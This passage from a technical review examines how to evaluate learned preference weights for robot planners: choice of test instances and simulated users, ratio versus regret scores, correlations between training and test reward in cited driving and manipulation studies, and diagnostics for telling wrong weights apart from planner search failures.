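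*Deliberately varied* instances show which change causes a failure. Suppose the experimenter varies only the comfort of plan E. The user prefers E to D once its comfort exceeds 0.44, but the robot, with weights (0.5, 0.5), doesn't switch to E until its comfort exceeds 0.90. Between these values the robot makes the wrong choice, and its relative reward falls steadily from 1 to 0.52, then jumps back to 1 when it switches. The failure wouldn't show up in tests at only 0.4 and 0.95.

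In the 2020 driving study, the five test scenes differed from the training scene only in the starting state of the other car. Tung and colleagues changed much more at once in their 2025 street-map experiment. Their training network had nine junctions and distances between 1 and 5, while distances in the test networks went up to 405. A good score on the test networks is impressive, but a bad one could come from the layout, the distances or the hills. Neither design measures how often a failure would occur in use, because the experimenters chose how often each condition appeared.

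An *adversarial* test searches for the instance on which a given estimate does worst. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest that this, unlike random testing, could yield a bound on the error on any test instance. Such a bound requires a search that provably finds the worst instance in a defined set, because trying many candidates can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. The set must also restrict the features. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's second theorem implies that an unrestricted search can drive relative reward down to 0, and the engineer would learn nothing from that result about the building where the robot will work.

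Some evidence suggests that searching for environments works better than sampling them at random. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the environments tried so far and uses it to pick the next, to find environments in which a user's answer would best separate competing weights. Learning from these environments gave more accurate rewards than learning from the same number of random ones, except against one random method in a navigation task. The search was used to choose questions rather than tests, but an environment that separates two candidate weight vectors may also separate a learned one from the true one. The same search with regret as its target therefore seems a natural way to build a test.

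For very rare failures, a targeted search may be the only practical option. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of risk measures, notes that standards for products such as autonomous cars can require failure probabilities of one in a million or less. By the formula above, a tester would need about three million random instances to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure.

### Choosing the simulated users

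Drawing the true weights uniformly at random can make the task too easy. Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021), in *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, simulated a fleet of robots that collects data from 17 protected areas but lacks the battery to visit them all. The weights represent how much the user values data from each area. With uniformly drawn weights, the fleet's initial plan, which treats all areas as equally valuable, was often close to optimal. In those cases, a learner that ignored every answer from the user would have scored well in both training and testing, with a gap close to zero.

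They therefore designed users for whom the value of an area grew with the square of its distance from the depot, plus random noise. Users also differed in how quickly repeat visits lost their value. This gave eight types of user, with 25 trials for each. A limited battery makes distant areas hard to reach, which is presumably why equal weights did worse on these users. The results describe only people with this preference or a similar one.

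A simple safeguard is to report the robot's score before it learns anything. In the 2025 street-map experiment, two measures, which compare the robot's actions and route with the ideal ones, were already at about 90% before the first question. A final score of 97% or 99% on these measures is therefore a gain of only about 7 or 9 percentage points. Tung and colleagues attribute the high starting scores to a reward that strongly favoured reaching the goal.

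Drawing users' weights uniformly can also favour one of the methods being compared. In *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) wanted to prepare a small set of plans that would include a nearly optimal one for every user. Their method picks weights one at a time, each where the existing plans serve a possible user worst, while the rival method picks weights uniformly at random. Uniformly drawn users would therefore have come from the same distribution as the rival's candidates. The experimenters instead drew 20 users from each method's samples. Learning from the uniform set stalled for users from the other set, while the reverse effect was negligible. An average over all users would have hidden this difference, so results for each group are worth reporting separately. Drawing users from a distribution that neither method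 uses would be a cleaner test still.

In both studies, Tung and colleagues drew 1,000 random weight vectors, sorted them into ten clusters and used the cluster centres as the users' true weights, which avoids testing ten users with the same preferences. But a cluster centre is an average, so it lies closer to the middle than the most extreme members of its cluster. The test may therefore leave out people who care about almost nothing but speed, and an estimate near the middle would harm those people most.

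The result of a comparison depends on how users choose their answers, as well as on their weights. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) compares two learners for robots that move among pedestrians. One assumes that people judge an uncertain outcome by its average value, and the other assumes that they distort probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. On held-out tests, each learner had lower regret than the other when the simulated users followed its own assumption, so an experiment with only one kind of user would have favored the learner that matched it.

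### Ratio or difference

Relative reward is easy to interpret when all rewards are positive. When they are all negative, the inverted ratio from the Dubins example applies, so a learned plan with a reward of −12 and a reference plan with a reward of −10 give a relative reward of 10/12, or 0.83. Tung and colleagues divided the difference in rewards by the size of the reference reward, which gives a loss of 20% for these two plans, whereas one minus the relative reward gives 17%.

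Suppose the designer adds 100 points for reaching the goal. Every plan reaches the goal, so the robot's choices stay the same and the user is no better off. But the two plans are now worth 88 and 90, so the relative reward has risen to 0.98.

| Change | Learned plan | Reference plan | Relative reward | Absolute regret | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | −10 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.8 |
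| Add 11 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Add 100 | 88 | 90 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Double all weights | −24 | −20 | 0.83 | 4 | 0.8 |

Adding 11 instead of 100 gives the two rewards opposite signs, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora say that such rewards need normalising. One way is to measure both plans from a stated baseline plan T₀ on the same instance:

(R(T̂, w*) − R(T₀, w*)) / (R(T*, w*) − R(T₀, w*))

The last column of the table shows this score for a baseline plan that was originally worth −20. The score is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the learned weights achieve. Adding a constant to the reward or changing its scale does not affect the score. The plan made with equal weights is a good baseline because comparing against it also shows what learning added. The score is negative if learning made the plan worse than the baseline. If the baseline plan is already optimal,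 the formula divides by zero. Such instances cannot show any benefit from learning, and the experimenter should count them separately.

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change absolute regret, but rescaling the weights does, so all users' weights must be normalized the same way. Absolute regret also gives large jobs more influence. Suppose the robot earns 2 of a possible 4 points on a short trip and 95 of a possible 100 on a long one. The mean relative reward is 0.73, although the robot earned 93% of all the points available. Absolute regret is 2 on the short trip and 5 on the long one, so it ranks the long trip as the worse failure. Regret suits a user for whom a lost point matters equally on any trip, as with minutes or money. The ratio suits one who wants every trip done well. Botros and colleagues reported both for their prepared plans. With three added samples, their method had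 a median regret of 0.17 and a median cost 1.08 times the optimum, against 0.23 and 1.16 for ten uniform samples. Both measures favor their method, so the choice between them matters little here, but readers can only tell this when both are reported.

### Mean or worst case

Two very different robots can have the same average score. A robot that scores 1 on 26 of 29 test instances and 0.4 on the other three has a mean of 0.94, and so does one that scores 0.94 every time. Most people would prefer the second robot for a task like carrying coffee.

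The 2025 results on the grid maps resemble the first robot's. Tung and colleagues' method had a mean loss of 0.70%, with a standard deviation of 6.58 percentage points. The best rival had a mean loss of 4.43%, with a standard deviation of 13.49 points. If the reference plans are optimal, no loss can be below zero, so Tung and colleagues' standard deviation, about nine times the mean, implies that most runs had almost no loss and a few had very large losses.

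The lowest score is useful to report alongside the mean, but it tends to fall as the number of instances grows, so it is only comparable between experiments of the same size. A percentile, or the average of the worst tenth, doesn't have this problem. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives bounds for all of these, and for the failure rate, from a limited number of independent simulation runs. The bounds assume that the simulator matches the real conditions exactly, including the variety of starting points, which few simulators of an office building would do.

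Averaging the gap itself can also hide differences between users, because a user who loses 0.3 on the test instance and one who gains 0.3 average to zero. The experimenter should keep the individual gaps and show their spread.

### When the planner is approximate

A plan can score above 1 only if the planner is approximate. Wilde and colleagues note this possibility for their monitoring fleet, whose tours they computed with an approximation algorithm. Suppose the best possible plan is worth 10, but the planner finds one worth 9 when given the true weights. If estimated weights lead it to a plan worth 9.5, that plan scores 9.5/9, or about 1.06.

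Capping the score at 1 would hide the ratios above 1 without correcting the error that caused them. On the same instance, another estimate whose plan is worth 8 would score 0.89 instead of its real 0.80, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the higher score. A few ratios above 1 are therefore a sign that many of the ratios below 1 are too high.

The optimiser in the 2020 driving experiments, L-BFGS, improves a path in small steps. It can stop at a path that no small change would improve, even though a very different path, such as one on the opposite side of the other car, would be better. Wilde and colleagues therefore compared each path L-BFGS returned with the paths they had sampled in advance, and if a stored path was better for the same weights, they used it instead. This takes little computation, because once the features of the stored paths are known, each comparison needs only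 one weighted sum.

To measure the gap, the experimenter has to apply the correction twice on every instance, using ŵ for the learned plan and w* for the reference plan. Using w* for both would improve the learned plan with information the robot doesn't have. Each test instance also needs its own table, because a stored path may be impossible from a different start, and its distance from the other car changes when that car moves. The table helps only if it contains a better path, so it makes a poor reference plan less likely but doesn't rule one out.

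If the learned plan still scores higher than the reference plan under w*, it should replace the reference plan, which can be done without further planning. When several methods are compared, the reference should be the best plan under w* that any of them found. Under ŵ, the reference plan should never score higher than the learned plan. If it does, the planner missed a better plan for the learned weights.

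### What to report

Published experiments often leave out what a reader needs. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found the number of trials behind a reported rate in only 70 of the papers. For the train-test gap, a reader needs at least:

- the distribution of the true weights, the rule for the users' answers, and the score of an untrained plan;
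- how the experimenter chose the training and test instances, and how many distinct ones there were, apart from the number of users and runs;
- the training score and the test score for every user and instance, not only the gap;
- absolute regret next to relative reward, with the units of the features, the length convention for the weights, and any added constant or baseline;
- the mean, the lowest score and the share of scores below a stated threshold, with confidence intervals;
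- the planner, any correction to its plans, and how many ratios were above 1 before the correction.

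## How well training reward has predicted test reward

Two experiments have compared the training and test rewards of thousands of estimates, and their results seem to conflict. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the two rewards in a driving simulation, which suggested that training reward predicts test reward well. Wilde and Alonso-Mora later found an average correlation of 0.48 in the same simulation and concluded that training reward does not reliably predict test reward.

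Both figures are Pearson coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. A coefficient of 1 means that plotting one score against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 means that the plot has no linear trend.

### The 2020 experiment

Wilde and colleagues tested which of two training measures better predicts path error in the test scenes, using 200 estimates for each of their 40 simulated users. The measures were path error in the training scene and weight error, defined as (1 − alignment)/2. Weight error is 0 when the learned weights point in the right direction and 1 when they point in the opposite direction.

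| Setting | Training path error with test path error | Weight error with test path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving, more features | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | no correlation | no correlation |

In the basic driving task, average test error rose in proportion to training error. The correlation between them was 0.92, so a linear fit to training error accounts for about 85% of the variance in test error, compared with about 8% for weight error.

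The second driving task added features such as lateral movement, acceleration, lowest speed and closest approach to the other car. With these features, training path error accounted for 64% of the variance, and Wilde and colleagues conclude that extra features can make the prediction less reliable. For the mobile robot, which used local features, neither measure was predictive.

When the weight error was below 0.01, the car took the best path in every test scene, but above that the test errors varied widely. This threshold probably doesn't apply to other problems. In the Dubins example, both estimates had an alignment of 0.98, which is equivalent to a weight error of 0.01, yet each lost some reward on at least one instance, with losses of up to 8%.

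### Three tasks with random estimates

Wilde and Alonso-Mora used 100 random weight vectors, with every entry between 0 and 1, in place of a learner's estimates, and they picked the users' weights from the same set. The experiment covered three tasks. The first was a Dubins vehicle with features for path length, jerk and closeness to people, and the second was the driving simulation with four features. In the third, Server, a robot arm serves drinks, and eight features describe which drink it picks and how it moves over a plate and a stove.

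They repeated the experiment with 40 random seeds and computed a separate correlation for each of the resulting 1,000 combinations of a user and an instance. They also computed Spearman coefficients, which compare the ranks of the scores instead of the scores themselves. A Spearman coefficient is 1 whenever a better training score always goes with a better test score, even if the relationship is curved.

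| Task | What predicts reward | Pearson mean | Median | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest | Spearman mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins | Training reward | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.50, 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Dubins | Alignment | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.28 | −0.30, 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Driving | Training reward | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 | −0.57, 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Driving | Alignment | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.39, 0.96 | 0.56 |
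| Server | Training reward | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.26 | −0.21, 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Server | Alignment | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.18 | −0.06, 0.87 | 0.42 |

The correlations vary widely between users. Training reward was no help for some users even in Server, the most predictable task, where half of the correlations are above 0.91 but the lowest is −0.21. A negative correlation means that estimates with better training scores tended to do worse on the test, as (0.5, 0.5) did compared with (0.024, 0.976) in the example with plans A to E.

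Wilde and Alonso-Mora call the driving correlations weak, which is true of the mean Pearson correlation, but the mean rank correlation is 0.76, with a median of 0.83. In driving, a better training score usually went with a better test score, though not in proportion. An engineer choosing the better of two estimates needs only the ranking, so for that purpose the driving result is more encouraging than Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest.

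Training reward was also not much better than alignment at predicting test reward, except on Server. For the Dubins vehicle, alignment was slightly better when judged by ranks. In 2020 the difference had been large, at 0.92 against 0.28.

Alignment could understate or overstate how well an estimate would perform. For some users and instances, most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 earned nearly the best possible reward, because almost any sensible weights led to a good plan. For one Dubins user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 scored below 0.25. However, Wilde and Alonso-Mora rescaled the rewards in each plot, so that score doesn't mean the user lost three quarters of the achievable reward.

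The Server task had the most features of the three and also the highest correlation, which complicates the idea that more features make prediction harder. Wilde and Alonso-Mora do not explain this result. They took the trajectories from an earlier study that had recorded them on a real robot, so the training and test instances may have had many similar plans.

### Why the driving results differ

The choice of score cannot explain much of the difference between the correlations of 0.92 and 0.48. When rewards are positive, path error equals one minus relative reward, so switching between them does not change the size of a correlation. The two experiments differ in at least four other ways. The explanations below are inferences from their designs, and neither paper tests them.

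**Pooling.** Wilde and colleagues report a single coefficient for all 40 users, so they presumably pooled the estimates of every user. Wilde and Alonso-Mora computed one coefficient per user and instance and then averaged. Pooling can create a strong correlation that exists for no individual user, as in this invented example with four estimates for each of two users:

| Estimate | User 1, training error | User 1, test error | User 2, training error | User 2, test error |
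|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Within each user's estimates, the correlation between training and test error is 0. Across all eight estimates it is 0.93, because user 2 has larger errors in both training and test. Real users could differ like this because path error is measured as a fraction of the best path's reward, so a user whose best path has a low reward will have large errors in every scene.

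A rough calculation shows how much of the difference pooling might explain. Let W be the variance of the errors among one user's estimates and B the variance of the average error between users. Suppose that each user has the same average error in training and testing, and that W is the same for everyone. If the correlation for each user is ρ, the pooled correlation is

(B + ρW) / (B + W)

B would have to be 5.5 times W to turn 0.48 into 0.92, so differences between users would make up 85% of the total variance.

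Pooling has the opposite effect on weight error, lowering its correlation to ρ√(W / (B + W)). Random estimates have much the same range of weight errors for every user, so weight error cannot account for the differences between users. If the correlation for each user is 0.45, as in the later experiment, B must be about 1.6 times W to lower it to the 0.28 that Wilde and colleagues found. The same ratio would raise the correlation for training error from 0.48 to 0.80. Pooling could therefore explain why the correlation for training error was higher in 2020 and the one for weight error lower, but it probably doesn't fully explain a training-error correlation as high as 0.92.

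Wilde and colleagues drew users' weights with any sign in their learning experiments, and probably did the same here. Wilde and Alonso-Mora later allowed only weights between 0 and 1. Two random vectors in that range have an average alignment of about 0.75, compared with 0 for vectors with weights of any sign. The later experiment therefore left out most of the badly wrong estimates, whose test reward is the easiest to predict because a car rewarded for leaving its lane will drive badly in every scene.

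In the example with plans A to E, the correlation between training and test reward is 0.21 if all directions with non-negative weights are equally likely. It rises to 0.65 if the weights can have any sign, with the same user, plans and two instances. The difference comes mostly from estimates that lead to plan B in training and plan D in the test, both poor choices. These estimates make up 11% of the non-negative directions but 39% of all directions.

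Wilde and colleagues do not state how they generated their 200 estimates per user. If they drew the estimates at random, most were far from the user's weights. If they made small changes to the user's weights instead, the estimates would have been much closer to one another, and range would explain less of the difference.

The 2020 test scenes changed only the other car's starting state, whereas Wilde and Alonso-Mora used randomly generated instances, some of them trivial. In two of the five driving scenes they plot, nearly every estimate was close to optimal for four of the five users. When all estimates do well on a test, their scores barely vary, so the correlation is low or erratic. Some of the low correlations may therefore come from scenes where almost any estimate would have satisfied the user.

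An engineer choosing between several estimates of one user's preference weights needs the correlation for individual users, so the later figures are more relevant. The pooled figure also reflects whether users who are hard to satisfy in training are hard to satisfy elsewhere, which doesn't help with that choice.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, changed the available options instead of the scene. They want to personalise the control settings of assistive devices such as exoskeletons. Their system learns how the settings affect the person, such as how much energy walking takes, and how much the person values these outcomes. It models the reward as a Gaussian process, a flexible curve fitted to the data, so it has no weights like those in the earlier experiments. So far they have tested it only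 on simulated users.

After learning from 1,000 comparisons, the system chose the combination of eight control settings that it predicted would be best out of 50,000. Park and Collins scaled each user's true reward to run from about 0 to 1 and measured how far the chosen combination fell short of the best one. The average shortfall was 0.063 for 30 users who matched the system's assumptions, and between 0.050 and 0.086 for three other kinds of user.

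They then made 210 restricted sets of options, each confining four of the eight settings to the low, middle or high third of their range. There are 70 ways to choose the four settings, and they used three combinations of ranges for each. A typical set contained about one in 81 of the original combinations, or around 600. The system had to choose again from each set without asking the user anything more.

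Two rules for choosing questions did about equally well when all the options were available, but one had a clearly smaller shortfall on the restricted sets. Park and Collins plot these shortfalls without stating their values, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. A comparison on the full set alone would have shown a tie, as it does for two estimates in the same equivalence region.

This was a mild test because every restricted option had been available during learning. The shortfall combines error in the learned reward with error in the system's prediction of what each setting does. The average over 210 sets for each user doesn't show how bad the worst set was.

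Most experiments with linear weights have reported only test scores. In their 2025 experiment, Tung and colleagues found average losses of 4.4% to 6.3% on the test grids for four ways of choosing questions, not counting their own full method. On street networks, the same four lost 0.3% to 3.5%. The large reward for reaching the goal there makes any other loss look small as a percentage, so the smaller losses don't show that the weights transferred better. Tung and colleagues plot the scores on the training map without giving the numbers, and they don't report whether the estimates that did best in training also did best in the tests.

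Larian and colleagues taught linear weights in many environments instead of one. In each of ten repetitions, they held out 10 of 50 environments and measured average regret on them. In grid worlds, regret was zero when they chose teaching environments for what each could add, and substantially higher when they chose at random. A gap between training and test performance is therefore not inevitable, even with new layouts. But they too report only the held-out score, so their results can't show whether the training score would have identified the good weights.

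The 2026 follow-up by Tung and colleagues does report correlations, but they measure something else. For each estimate, they computed the learned and the true reward of many combinations of feature values, arranged in a regular grid, and correlated the two. Their method reached 0.998 for a simulated lunar lander, 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee over a table, and 0.906 for street navigation. On such a grid the features vary independently, so the correlation equals

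Σ w*ᵢŵᵢsᵢ² / (√(Σ w*ᵢ²sᵢ²) · √(Σ ŵᵢ²sᵢ²))

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i over the grid. If all features have the same spread, this is exactly the alignment. Otherwise, it is the alignment after multiplying each weight by the spread of its feature. The measure does take account of how much each feature varies, which is an improvement, but it doesn't involve a planner. In the example with plans A to E, the estimate (0.5, 0.5) would score 0.93, and it still loses 42% of the achievable reward on the test instance.

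### What a correlation implies for one estimate

The correlation r between training and test scores describes a whole collection of estimates, but a robot plans with one estimate at a time. For a single estimate, knowing the training score multiplies the typical error in predicting the test score by √(1 − r²). If the two scores have a joint normal distribution, the better of two random estimates in training is also the better one in the test with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

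| Correlation | Remaining prediction error | Chance that the better one in training is better in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 39% | 87% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.48 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.28 | 96% | 59% |

With a correlation of 0.48, knowing the training score reduces uncertainty about the test score by only an eighth. Still, of two estimates, the one with the higher training score also has the higher test score about two times in three. For driving, the mean rank correlation of 0.76 implies that this happens about 78% of the time. These chances are approximate because real scores tend to cluster at a few values.

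These figures apply to estimates drawn from the same collection as those in the experiment. A learner usually ends with estimates that score close to 1 in training, and the correlation over all estimates may come mostly from bad ones that it has already ruled out. In the example with plans A to E, all the estimates that fit the user's answers have the same training reward, so no correlation can be computed, although more than half of them fail the test. Measuring how well training reward predicts test reward for a particular learner would require correlating the scores of the estimates that learner produces, and neither of the two large experiments reports this.

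A correlation also doesn't measure the gap between training and test reward. If every estimate earned half as much relative reward in the test as in training, the correlation would be 1, but an estimate with a perfect training score would lose half of the achievable reward in the test. An engineer predicting a test score therefore needs the fitted line and the scatter around it, as well as the correlation coefficient.

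A low training score is more informative about a single estimate than a high one. If the planner is exact, a relative reward below 1 proves that the learned weights differ enough from the user's to make a plan worse, whatever the correlation is. The weights may still do well elsewhere, as the estimate (0.024, 0.976) shows, but a low score is a reason to ask the user more questions before the robot moves to another building.

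## Signs that separate a poor estimate from a good one

A low test score can have causes other than wrong learned weights. The planner may have missed the best plan, a feature may have different units in the new building, or the scoring method may make a small loss look large. An engineer can narrow down the cause by comparing the training and test scores and then looking at the plans.

### Four patterns of training and test reward

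The example with plans A to E can produce any combination of high and low scores, depending on the learned weight on speed, w₁. The user's true w₁ is 0.3. In the table, a relative reward of at least 0.9 counts as high.

| Training score | Test score | Learned w₁ | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1) | High (1) | 0.14 to 0.47 | Weights good enough for these two instances |
| High (1) | Low (0.58) | 0.47 to 0.86 | A poor estimate, once the engineer has ruled out other causes |
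| Low (0.53) | Low (0.58) | Above 0.86 | A poor estimate or a wrong model, with the same proviso |
| Low (0.87) | High (1) | Below 0.14 | A poor estimate, and a test on which the error does no harm |

A fixed threshold such as 0.9 doesn't account for how easy an instance is, so the score with equal weights is again a useful baseline. In the example, the estimate after two answers is (0.5, 0.5), so an untrained robot would have received the same perfect training score.

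An estimate can also score high on both instances by luck. The user's first answer ruled out only values of w₁ above 6/7, so the midpoint estimate was 3/7, or about 0.43, which earns 1 on both instances. The second answer was also truthful, but it moved the midpoint to 0.5, which created the gap and made the robot plan worse even though it had more information.

A high training score with a low test score is the usual sign of a poor estimate, but other faults can cause it. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on rewards that carry over to new settings, describes two ways a learned reward can fail in a new setting. It may fit the training data without capturing what the person wanted, or it may capture the preference in the training setting but still lead to unreliable behaviour among new objects or layouts. Asking the user the same kind of question again would help only with the first problem.

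When both scores are low, looking only at the gap between them would miss the problem. A robot that has asked one question may plan badly even on the training instance, because one answer leaves most weights possible. Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give rules for diagnosing a spam filter with a 20% test error. If the training error is much lower than the test error, the filter has overfitted, and more data should help. If the training error is also high, the filter probably has too few features. The second rule doesn't carry over directly to preference learning, because the filter's training error measures how well it fits its own data, whereas relative reward measures a plan that the learner never tried to fit. A closer counterpart to Ng's training error is the share of the user's answers that the learned weights fail to reproduce.

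An estimate can earn low training reward but high test reward because the test instance is easy. In the 2025 street-map experiment by Tung and colleagues, even an untrained robot scored about 90%, so a poor estimate could also score well in such a test. The estimate's error can also happen to suit the test, as it does for (0.024, 0.976) in the test with D and E. In both cases, the low training score is still evidence that the estimate is poor.

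### What wrong weights do to the plans

Wrong weights cause failures only on certain instances. With two features, the learned and true weights lead to different plans exactly when the best plan switches at some value of w₁ between them. In the example, the test instance has such a switch between the true 0.3 and the learned 0.5, but the training instance doesn't. With more features, the experimenter can look for a switch by moving the weights in small steps along the straight line from ŵ to w*.

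If the weights are to blame, losses in simulation should occur only on instances with a switch between the learned and true weights, where the robot has to make a trade-off that training left open. Dozens of instances following this pattern are strong evidence that the weights are to blame. A single large loss on an instance without such a switch shows that something else is wrong, perhaps in addition to the weights.

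Instances that force a trade-off are often also harder to plan for, which can mimic this sign. A box in the robot's way makes it choose between a short route and a safe one, but it also creates two separate routes, and an optimiser may settle on the worse one. A missing feature can also mimic the sign if it matters only in narrow spaces, where the trade-off is sharpest.

Another sign of a poor estimate is an abrupt change to a different type of plan, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. Roboticists call these types homotopy classes. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) places two paths with the same start and end in the same class if one can bend continuously into the other without touching an obstacle. Wrong weights can push the robot into a different class.

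This sign is weak on its own, because a planner that improves its path in small steps can get stuck in one class. In *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024), planners that start to the left and right of an obstacle return different paths, each the best in its own neighbourhood. The starting guess can therefore decide the side, whatever the weights are. A change of side can also be correct. *Online Motion Planning Over Multiple Homotopy Classes with Gaussian Process Inference* (2019) describes a robot that plans to pass to the right of a moving obstacle. As the obstacle approaches, a robot that only adjusts its existing path gets pushed into a corner and collides. Switching to the left would have avoided the collision.

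A learned plan that differs in type from the reference plan on the same instance, such as a path that passes an obstacle on the other side, suggests a poor estimate. Because the planner's starting guess can also cause this difference, the experimenter can start the planner on each side of the obstacle, with both the learned weights ŵ and the reference weights w*, and keep the best path for each set of weights. If the two best paths still pass on different sides, the starting guess is an unlikely explanation. Plans of the same type are only weak evidence of a good estimate, since wrong weights can also make a path gradually worse.

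Stronger evidence comes from comparing estimates that tied in training. The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) both earn 1 on the training instance, but in the test they earn 1 and 0.58. Both are tested with the same planner, features and instance, so the difference must come from the weights, provided that the planner always returns the same plan for the same weights. Planners that rely on random sampling often don't, and running each estimate several times can check for this. If ten runs with (0.5, 0.5) all return D and ten with (0.4, 0.6) all return E, chance in the planner is not a plausible explanation.

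*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. If estimates separate in the test, training did not determine which one to choose, but judging which is better requires the true reward or the user. When the true weights are unknown, disagreement among posterior samples is a similar warning sign.

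The features of the plans give the most specific evidence. Let Δ = φ(T̂) − φ(T*) be the features of the learned plan minus those of the reference plan. The learned plan is the best one under ŵ, and the reference plan is the best one under w*, so

ŵ · Δ ≥ 0 and w* · Δ ≤ 0

With two features and positive weights, both conditions can hold for different plans only if one entry of Δ is positive and the other negative. The learned plan must have more of the feature whose weight is too high. In the example, the estimate gives speed too much weight, and D minus E is (0.8, −0.7), so the robot is faster and less comfortable than the user wants. The same must be true on every other instance where the plans differ, so wrong weights alone could not explain a robot that is too fast on some deliveries and too slow on others.

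With more features, individual entries can have either sign, because a car that overvalues speed may change lanes in one scene and stay behind in another. Subtracting one condition from the other still gives (ŵ − w*) · Δ ≥ 0 on every instance, so the differences should point in the direction of the weight error overall. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, for example, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) used three inverse reinforcement learning methods to teach a simulated point to reach a goal among obstacles. One method failed to lower a weight that penalised distance from the start, and the point was drawn back towards the start as it neared the end of its paths.

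A consistent direction is strong evidence against random planner errors, but a planner can also be consistently biased. For example, a planner that always starts from a straight line may return paths that are too short on every instance. A feature with the wrong scale has the same effect as a wrong weight, because doubling a feature changes the score as much as doubling its weight.

### Testing for planner failure

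The condition ŵ · Δ ≥ 0 also provides a test of the planner. It requires scoring both plans with the learned weights, although the true weights are the right ones for measuring reward. If

ŵ · φ(T*) > ŵ · φ(T̂)

the search failed, because a plan with a higher score was available and the planner didn't return it. If the returned plan scores higher, the planner did better by its own standard than the reference plan would have, and the learned weights rank the two plans differently from the user.

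Ng (2022) calls this the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning*. His first example is a speech recogniser that outputs "I love robots" when the speaker said "I love machine learning". If the recogniser's scoring function gives the correct sentence a higher score than the output, the search needs work. Otherwise, the scoring function does.

On the test instance with D and E, the weights (0.5, 0.5) give D a score of 0.50 and E a score of 0.45. The planner returned D, so the search did not cause the error. If the learned weights were (0.4, 0.6) instead, D would score 0.42 and E would score 0.52, so a planner that still returned D would have missed a better plan. The user gets the same bad plan and the same relative reward of 0.58 in both cases, but asking more questions could help only in the first.

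The comparison plan can be any plan that the user clearly prefers to the robot's, even if it isn't optimal, so the test also works outside simulation. Ng illustrates this with a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. If a human pilot lands more smoothly, the engineer can score the pilot's flight under the helicopter's reward function, even though a better landing may exist.

Ng recommends running the test on every failure and counting the results. If the test attributes 95% of failures to the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of them. The 5% estimate can be too low, because the test compares only two plans. Suppose the test instance also allowed a plan F, with a speed of 0.6 and comfort of 0.7, and the planner missed it with both sets of weights.

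| Plan | Score with weights (0.5, 0.5) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| D, returned | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| E, used as reference | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| F, missed | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The test would attribute the loss to the weights, and they do rank D and E in the wrong order. But a better search would return F under both the learned and the true weights, and the loss would disappear without the engineer asking the user another question. The opposite result proves that the search failed, but once the engineer has repaired the planner, it may find a plan that scores even higher under the learned weights and that the user dislikes.

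Wrong weights and a failed search can be hard to tell apart. On a map with four obstacles, Mehrdad and colleagues found that one rival method gave obstacle avoidance too much weight. Every path that started behind the obstacles got stuck in a local minimum, where no small change could improve it, and never reached the goal. With the weights from Mehrdad and colleagues' own method, paths reached the goal from the other starting positions they tried, so different weights were enough to fix the problem. But a path around the obstacles might still have cost less under the faulty weights, in which case a better solver could have found it. Computing the cost of one such path under those weights would show whether it did.

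### Other causes of a drop

A trivial instance, on which almost any weights lead to a good plan, distorts the comparison because it can give a poor estimate a high score in training or hide its error in the test. The experimenter can check for this by planning with a hundred random weight vectors and counting how many earn a relative reward near 1. If w₁ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, 71% of estimates earn the full reward on the example's training instance, compared with 47% on its test instance. A random estimate would therefore tend to earn less on the test instance, even though nobody had fitted it to the training instance. The experimenter has to repeat the check for each user, because an instance can be trivial for only some users, like the driving scenes of Wilde and Alonso-Mora.

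Relative reward can make a negligible loss look large when the reference plan's reward is near zero. If the reference plan is worth 0.02 and the learned plan 0.01, the relative reward is 0.5, which is worse than D's 0.58. But the user loses only 0.01, compared with 0.25 for D. An evaluator can check for this by looking at absolute regret and at the difference between the best and worst plans on the instance. If the loss is small both in absolute terms and relative to that difference, the low ratio is no reason to change the weights. If the loss is a large share of that difference, it may matter, and the score needs a suitable baseline.

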